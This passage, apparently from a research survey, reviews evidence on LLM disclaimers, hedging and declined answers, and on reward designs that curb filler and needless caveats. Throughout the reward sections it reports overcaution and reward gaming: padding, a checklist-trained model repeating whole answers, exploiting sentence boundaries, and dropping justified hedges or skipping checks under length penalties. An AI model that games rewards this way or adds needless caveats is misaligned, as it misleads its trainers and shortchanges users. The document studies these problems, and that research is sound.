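| 2024 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5%, and others |
| 2025 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8%, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 0% |

The yearly averages make the decline look smoother than it was. The study lists nine language models for 2024, so if each counted equally, Gemini 1.5 Flash contributed more than six points of that year's 7.5-point average. The other models were already close to zero. The fall within OpenAI's models is more convincing because it doesn't depend on which companies the researchers included.

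Disclaimers also became rarer when models interpreted medical images, but the published 2025 average of 1.05% looks wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images, and the rates given for that year's four models average about 10%. Across all the image models, those that diagnosed more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers. This could mean that developers remove warnings as models improve, or only that newer models are both more accurate and less cautious.

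The study deliberately excluded advice to consult a doctor from its count. A model's measured rate would therefore have dropped even if it had stopped writing "I am not a doctor" and started ending every answer with "see your doctor". The results show a steep fall in one standard caveat, but they don't show that caveats fell in general.

They are still evidence that newer training methods don't inevitably add more warnings. The checklist reward that Mahmoud and colleagues tested made disclaimers more common, but disclaimers became less common in commercial models over these three years, perhaps because developers had begun to discourage them. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause because the companies don't publish how they design such safety features.

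There is little evidence on more recent versions. *Measuring Personality Drift Across LLM Model Versions*, a small unsigned test, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash tended to begin with context and caveats where Claude Opus 4.6 began with the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro no longer showed this difference. GPT-5.5 hedged slightly more than the Claude model, but the difference was not significant.

### How often current models decline to answer

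Current models differ much more in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions on subjects including law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced a harder version by removing questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort answered 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it got about 12% wrong and left about 9% without a full answer. That makes its hallucination rate roughly 57%. In November the firm announced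 a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, with under two billion parameters, had the third-lowest rate at 8%, and another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, on the earlier version of *AA-Omniscience*. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The net score discourages this, because a refusal adds nothing, while an answer raises the expected score whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

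A model's effort setting may matter too. In late October the firm reported a rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% at medium effort. If both figures come from the same questions, the model declined less often at higher effort, with no change in its training.

These results show that leading developers have not settled on one way of handling doubt, but they don't measure how often a model writes "possibly" in the answers it gives, or how much filler those answers contain. A model could readily decline to answer some questions and still write firm, concise answers to the rest.

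### What developers ask for

Developers' published guidance opposes needless hedging. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, rules out excessive qualifications and ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, lists needless caveats among the familiar failures of an overcautious assistant. It also tells Claude to be open about how confident it is and generally to avoid deliberate vagueness.

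A developer who has ranked the five outcomes still has to choose how far apart to score them. Suppose a firm right answer earns 4 points, a hedged right answer 3, no answer 2, a hedged wrong answer 1 and a firm wrong answer 0. If the model has probability p of being right, a firm answer earns 4p on average, a hedged answer 1 + 2p, and no answer 2. All three are equal when p is 50%. Above that, a firm answer earns the most, and below it, giving no answer does, so hedging never earns more than both alternatives.

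If a confident wrong answer instead loses 2 points, a firm answer earns 6p − 2, and hedging is the best choice whenever the model is between 50% and 75% sure. Under the earlier reward, hedging is never the best choice, yet both rewards follow the same written ranking. Someone who has read only the guidance can't tell which reward, if either, a company used.

### Why the cause is hard to identify

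Companies keep most details of their training rewards private. Juzek and Ward note that major developers obscure how they collect human feedback and that many of the datasets are not public. Reinhart and colleagues could not determine which part of tuning had changed the models' style.

The known details of Llama's training make its hedges poor evidence for the effect of sentence-level penalties. According to Juzek and Ward, preference training for Llama 3 also used DPO, so the changes between the base and tuned versions are more useful as a baseline for ordinary tuning. To show that sentence-level penalties increase hedging, an experiment that adds them would have to produce more hedging than this baseline.

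Even a comparison of base and tuned versions of the same model mixes the effects of several kinds of training. Besides training on people's preferences, tuned Llama models have learned from example answers and been trained in safety and tool use. Example answers alone can have a large effect, as with FAITH's three-word biographies. Juzek and colleagues call their second measure a preference shift, but it compares only base models with fully tuned ones, so it can't separate the effect of people's preferences from that of the examples.

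*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* found less varied grammar and vocabulary in newer, tuned models than in older, untuned ones, but the models differed in both age and tuning, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines models' overuse of a figure of speech in which a writer corrects a statement for emphasis, as in "not a tool, but a partner". The paper names human feedback as the probable main cause but describes this as an inference, because it did not compare base models with tuned ones.

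Instructions can also change a chatbot's style after training. The unsigned test of personality drift used three added instructions to change how much a model explained and how readily it volunteered opinions. Chatbots usually run with a *system prompt*, a set of instructions from the developer that users may not see, so the same model can hedge differently in an app and through a programming interface.

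Researchers can use open models to separate some of these causes. The Allen Institute for AI has published the whole training process for its OLMo models, including the data. Juzek and colleagues suggest checking whether the patterns their measure detects are already present in that data, and adding controlled amounts of a bias to see how much a model learns. Researchers could likewise count hedges in the example answers, in the preferred and rejected answers, and in the model's own writing after each stage. If hedging rose before any reward training began, the example answers would be the more likely cause.

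## Reward designs that keep claims firm and answers short

Developers can try to prevent evasive writing without knowing exactly which part of training causes it. They can change the reward so that filler, omissions or needless hedges no longer raise it, but a change that stops one of these habits may increase the reward for another.

### Checking whether each sentence is needed

Mahmoud and colleagues found that checklist rewards tend to produce very long answers when they only count what an answer includes. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the checklist but adds a check on every sentence. Its method, FORK, divides an answer into units of about one sentence each, leaving out greetings and headings. A language model judges whether each unit is necessary and whether it is correct.

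Precision, P, is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. Coverage, C, is the weighted share of checklist items that the answer meets. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two:

(1 + β²)PC / (β²P + C)

When β is 1, precision and coverage count equally, and a higher β gives coverage more weight. A harmonic mean stays low if either number is low. If precision is 0.9 and coverage is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18, so a model can't get a high reward by writing one perfect sentence.

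To identify the necessary units, FORK assigns one point of credit to each checklist item the answer meets and splits that point equally among the units that help meet the item. Suppose the checklist for the bridge question has three equally weighted items: when the record began, when it ended, and which bridge took the record.

| Unit | Items it helps to meet | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge took the record when it opened in 1937. | Start | 1 |
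| The Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge took the record in 1964. | End (shared), new holder | 1.5 |
| The Golden Gate Bridge's record ended in 1964. | End (shared) | 0.5 |
| The bridge is a famous landmark. | None | 0 |

The grader sets a credit threshold for each answer, and sets it lower for questions that call for a list. If the threshold here is 0.6, only the first two units are necessary. Both are correct, so precision is 0.5, coverage is 1 and the reward is 0.67. Deleting the landmark sentence raises the reward to 0.80, and deleting the repeated sentence as well raises it to 1. A reward for coverage alone would be 1 for all three versions.

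FORK uses the shared credit only to help decide which units are necessary. It judges units separately but gives the whole answer a single reward.

Ryu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions. The win rates below show how often GPT-5.4, judging without the checklist, chose the trained model's answer over the untrained model's. The last column is for HealthBench, a separate medical test.

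| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Characters per answer | Win rate | Win rate, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Coverage, with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| Comparison of whole answers | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

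FORK's answers were 2.6 times shorter than those from training on coverage alone, and its coverage was about three points lower. With β at 1.25, coverage matched that of coverage-only training, and answers were 2.1 times shorter. The 10.6% and 22.1% that the paper's abstract gives as starting points for the two win rates are actually the results for OnlineRubrics, a rival method that adds checklist items during training.

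The model trained on coverage alone sometimes repeated whole answers. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, it answered, wished the user well and signed off as "Qwen", then gave the same advice again under new headings. FORK stopped the repetition, but its answers were still 45% longer than the untrained model's.

Judging each sentence therefore doesn't have to encourage filler. But judging complete answers worked almost as well for length and win rate. In that version, a language model compared each answer with the untrained model's on coverage, correctness and whether every part was needed. FORK's main advantage over that version was five more points of coverage.

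Adding "every part is needed" and "every claim is correct" to the checklist barely helped. A long answer usually fails both items, but they account for only a small part of the total reward, so adding text to meet other items can still increase it.

FORK's results also depend on how it identifies necessary units. When the grader judged necessity directly, without shared credit, answers averaged 4,312 characters and the win rate was 44.0%. The researchers compared the two approaches on 723 units from 40 answers by deleting the units each had marked unnecessary. Coverage barely fell with the credit method until 40% of the units were gone, but fell gradually from the start with direct judgement.

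FORK also removes one incentive to hedge. Under the grader's instructions, a hedge "does not lower the bar" for correctness, so a false claim such as "It may have kept the record until 1981" should still fail. But adding "may" to a true claim doesn't lower the reward, so training gives the model no incentive to drop needless hedges. The study didn't count hedges before and after training.

One weakness is that a useful fact missing from the checklist lowers precision as much as filler does. The model may also exploit the boundaries between units. In the version with direct judgement, average length rose from 4,312 to 5,775 characters when the researchers divided answers at line breaks instead of sentences. This may be because a line can hold several sentences, so filler can share a line with a useful fact without adding a unit.

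### A checklist of facts the model already knows

Rewarding completeness can encourage a model to state things it doesn't know. Lin and colleagues saw this when they trained a model to prefer answers containing facts it had never learned. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* builds each checklist from the model's own knowledge to avoid this problem.

Before training, the researchers sampled eight answers to each question from the base model and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They kept the supported claims, then removed duplicates and less important facts. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, this left an average of 11 facts per question.

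During training, a checker marks each fact on the list as correctly stated, contradicted or missing. If K facts are correct, X are contradicted and M are missing, the two checklist rewards are:

- **Coverage:** K/(K + X + M)
- **Checklist precision:** K/(K + X)

Suppose the list has ten facts, and an answer states six correctly and leaves out four. Coverage is 0.6 and precision is 1. Adding a seventh fact raises coverage to 0.7 if the model gets it right, or lowers precision to 0.86 if it gets it wrong. If the two rewards have equal weight, adding it raises the expected reward when the model is more than 59% likely to be right. Under precision alone, adding a doubtful fact would always lower the expected reward.

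A third reward covers claims that aren't on the list. Another trained model estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and the reward is the average of these estimates. The table shows the results of changing the mixture. The "supported claims" score is calculated like VeriScore's recall, with a target of 32 claims for LongWiki and 64 for LongFact. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's.

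| Reward | Supported claims, LongWiki | Precision, LongWiki | Supported claims, LongFact | Win rate, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.661 | 43.5% | 0.614 | – |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 42.4% | 0.729 | 95.0% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 0.681 | 55.2% | 0.776 | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 72.4% | 0.633 | 36.8% |

On LongWiki, the truthfulness reward raised precision the most but cut the supported-claims score by 44%. Combining it with the checklist prevented that loss. On LongFact, the score stayed close to the base model's even without the checklist, so rewarding truthfulness alone doesn't always make a model say less. Adding the checklist still raised the score considerably.

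During training on all the rewards, responses grew from about 100 tokens to about 700. The researchers attribute most of this growth to the coverage reward.

Some of the added text can be filler. In the paper's example, a tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered a question about the lawyer Amal Clooney before and after this training. The later answer corrected her date of birth, her Oxford college and her American law school. It also added sections on her "impact and legacy" and general remarks about her work inspiring others. Such remarks are easy to accept as true, so they can raise the average truthfulness score. One example isn't enough to tell how common this was.

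### Counting hedges or scoring confidence

The phrase-counting penalty in *ClaimDiff-RL* roughly halved hedging, but it doesn't distinguish warranted hedges from strategic ones. Once a caption has more hedges than the penalty allows, deleting "possibly" raises the reward by the same proportion whether the model is 55% or 99% sure. A model could avoid the penalty by stating a doubtful claim firmly, leaving the claim out, or using a hedge that isn't on the list.

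Another approach is to ask the model how confident it is in a claim and score that number. The *Brier score* for one claim is (q − o)², where q is the stated confidence and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model says with 70% confidence that the Golden Gate Bridge lost its record for the longest suspension span in 1964. The claim is true, so the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it were false, the score would be 0.49.

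| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The model gets its best (lowest) expected score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the model states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The choice of q affects only the second term, which is smallest when q equals p. Scoring rules that favour honest confidence in this way are called *proper*.

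The Brier score can't be the whole reward, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues instead gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracted the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. In their experiments, this made confidence much more accurate without making answers less accurate, while ordinary reinforcement learning made confidence less accurate.

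Longer answers need more than one confidence number. *Think Through Uncertainty* requires a confidence number for each claim, and Band and colleagues score the predictions a reader makes from the finished text.

Summing Damani and colleagues' reward over every claim in an answer would bring back the incentive to pad, because a claim with a 20% chance of being right would add an expected 0.04 and a trivial claim that is certain to be right would add 1. A fixed penalty per claim, like the one in *Think Through Uncertainty*, would deter wild guesses but not trivial claims.

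The same reward can also favour vagueness. The answer "1964" with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49, while "the twentieth century" with a 99% chance has one of 0.98. Short factual questions largely avoid this problem because the checker can require the exact year. An open-ended answer would need a separate check for specific detail.

Scoring a number reported alongside an answer also doesn't constrain the wording. A model could give "95%" as its confidence and still write "possibly 1964". To affect the wording, the reward has to score the hedge itself as a statement of confidence. Suppose readers take "possibly" to mean 40% and a plain statement to mean 100%. The table gives the expected Brier score for each wording.

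| Model's chance of being right | "1964" | "Possibly 1964" |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The Brier score favours the firm wording when the model is 95% sure and the hedge when it is 40% sure. A penalty for each hedge would favour the firm wording in both cases. But people disagree about what "possibly" means, so the score depends on which readers, or which model of a reader, the developers choose.

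### Reward units and answer length

The way training distributes rewards over the text can also cause filler to spread. Rewards that cancel out and min-form credit can both help prevent this. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, tested another approach, which gives each short segment its own reward and adjusts that reward for the segment's position in the answer.

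One method started a new segment wherever the next token was hard for the starting model to predict, which usually gave segments of a few words. Its reward model learned from comparisons of whole answers, using the average segment score to predict which answer people would prefer. PPO then maximized the sum of the segment rewards instead of their average, which can encourage longer text.

To correct the scores, the researchers estimated the mean and spread of scores at each relative position in an answer. They subtracted the mean from each segment's score and divided the result by the spread. If segments near the end average 0.2, a closing segment that scores 0.2 gets a corrected score of 0. They then split each segment's reward equally among its tokens.

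The table shows results for Phi3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on AlpacaEval. The win rates are adjusted for answer length.

| Version | Characters per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1,473 | 18.9% |
| One reward for the whole answer | 2,164 | 27.1% |
| Rewards for sentences or clauses | 2,626 | 25.6% |
| Rewards for tokens | 1,940 | 27.8% |
| Rewards for segments | 2,257 | 31.1% |
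| Segments, without adjustment | 2,446 | 19.6% |
| Segments, same adjustment at every position | 2,420 | 17.3% |
| Segments, full reward repeated on every token | 1,795 | 26.3% |

Training with sentence rewards made answers 21% longer than training with a whole-answer reward, and the length-adjusted win rate was slightly lower. The unadjusted win rate was higher, at 32.9% against 29.1%. This is some of the more direct evidence that sentence-level rewards can encourage padding, but the comparison isn't exact because each version had its own reward model and the "sentences" also ended at commas and colons.

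Segment rewards avoided most of the extra length, but only with the position adjustment. They also depended on how the algorithm divided each segment's reward among its tokens. If a ten-token segment scores −0.3, repeating that score on every token makes the total penalty −3. Yin and colleagues found that this punished long answers too heavily. They also found that placing the reward on one token and giving the others 0 led to answers of 2,666 characters.

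The method was less successful at limiting length on one of the two other models tested. Segment rewards produced answers only 2% longer than a whole-answer reward did on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but 16% longer on another version of Phi. The study didn't measure hedging in any of the three models.

### Rewarding corrections and retractions

A reward can also encourage a model to fix a doubtful claim. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried this with Gemma-3-12B in *Features as Rewards*. They used *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One probe finds checkable claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false. If that probability is at least 70%, the model receives a separate prompt to maintain, correct or retract the claim.

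Two more probes estimate whether a correction or retraction has dealt with the error, and their estimates serve as the reward. A specific correction could earn up to 0.95, but a retraction only about 0.62. The researchers also adjusted the rewards during training to target three corrections for every two retractions.

The model learned to retract false claims more easily than to correct them. After 60 training steps, it retracted about half of the false claims the probes caught but corrected only 2% to 3%. By step 360, it corrected about 23% and retracted 32% when it could choose the best of 32 attempts.

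The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. That figure has three parts:

- **35 points** came from inserting corrections and retractions into the answer while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- **13 points** came from the errors that these insertions resolved.
- **10 points** came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.

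Training by itself barely changed the number of checkable claims in the model's answers, which averaged 63.4 without insertions, compared with 63.6 before training. In 1,000 comparisons of these answers, a Gemini model preferred the trained version 50.9% of the time. With insertions, the average fell to 59.1 claims.

The insertions averaged about 180 tokens during training, and the system flagged roughly six claims per answer, so a finished answer could contain around 1,000 tokens of corrections and retractions.

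Prasad and colleagues didn't count hedge words, but retractions also express doubt. Before training, the model maintained 29% to 44% of the true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. Afterwards, it maintained almost none. The complete system wrongly flagged about 0.9 true claims per answer, so the model could needlessly retract or change a true claim in nearly every answer. The reward rules give no credit for maintaining a true claim, and adding such credit would give the model an incentive to do so.

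### What length penalties remove

A plain length penalty can discourage warranted hedges along with filler, and Lamparth and colleagues found that one such penalty made a model overconfident. How strongly a length penalty discourages hedges depends on its design.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* penalizes length only after 850 tokens, and the penalty grows steadily to a full point at 2,048 tokens. A ten-token hedge adds nothing to the penalty below the threshold and about 0.008 above it. This does little to discourage individual hedges, and it lets a model fill an answer with safe sentences until it reaches 850 tokens.

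For questions with answers that a program can check, developers can apply the length penalty only to correct answers. One such reward gives a wrong answer 0 and a correct answer 1 − αs, where s rises from 0 to 1 as the answer gets longer relative to other correct answers. With α at 0.4, every correct answer earns at least 0.6, so a long correct answer always earns more than a short wrong one.

This design protects accuracy better than it protects honest doubt. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right about 1964 and writes "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1964". That sentence and a plain "1964" both earn 0 if the year is wrong, but the plain answer earns more if the year is right, because it is shorter. The model therefore gains by dropping a justified hedge.

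Penalizing the length of a model's reasoning can also encourage shortcuts. For instance, a model looking for spelling mistakes in a long text can save tokens by checking each paragraph as a whole instead of each word. Its final answer may be just as short and firm as before, but the model is more likely to have missed a mistake.
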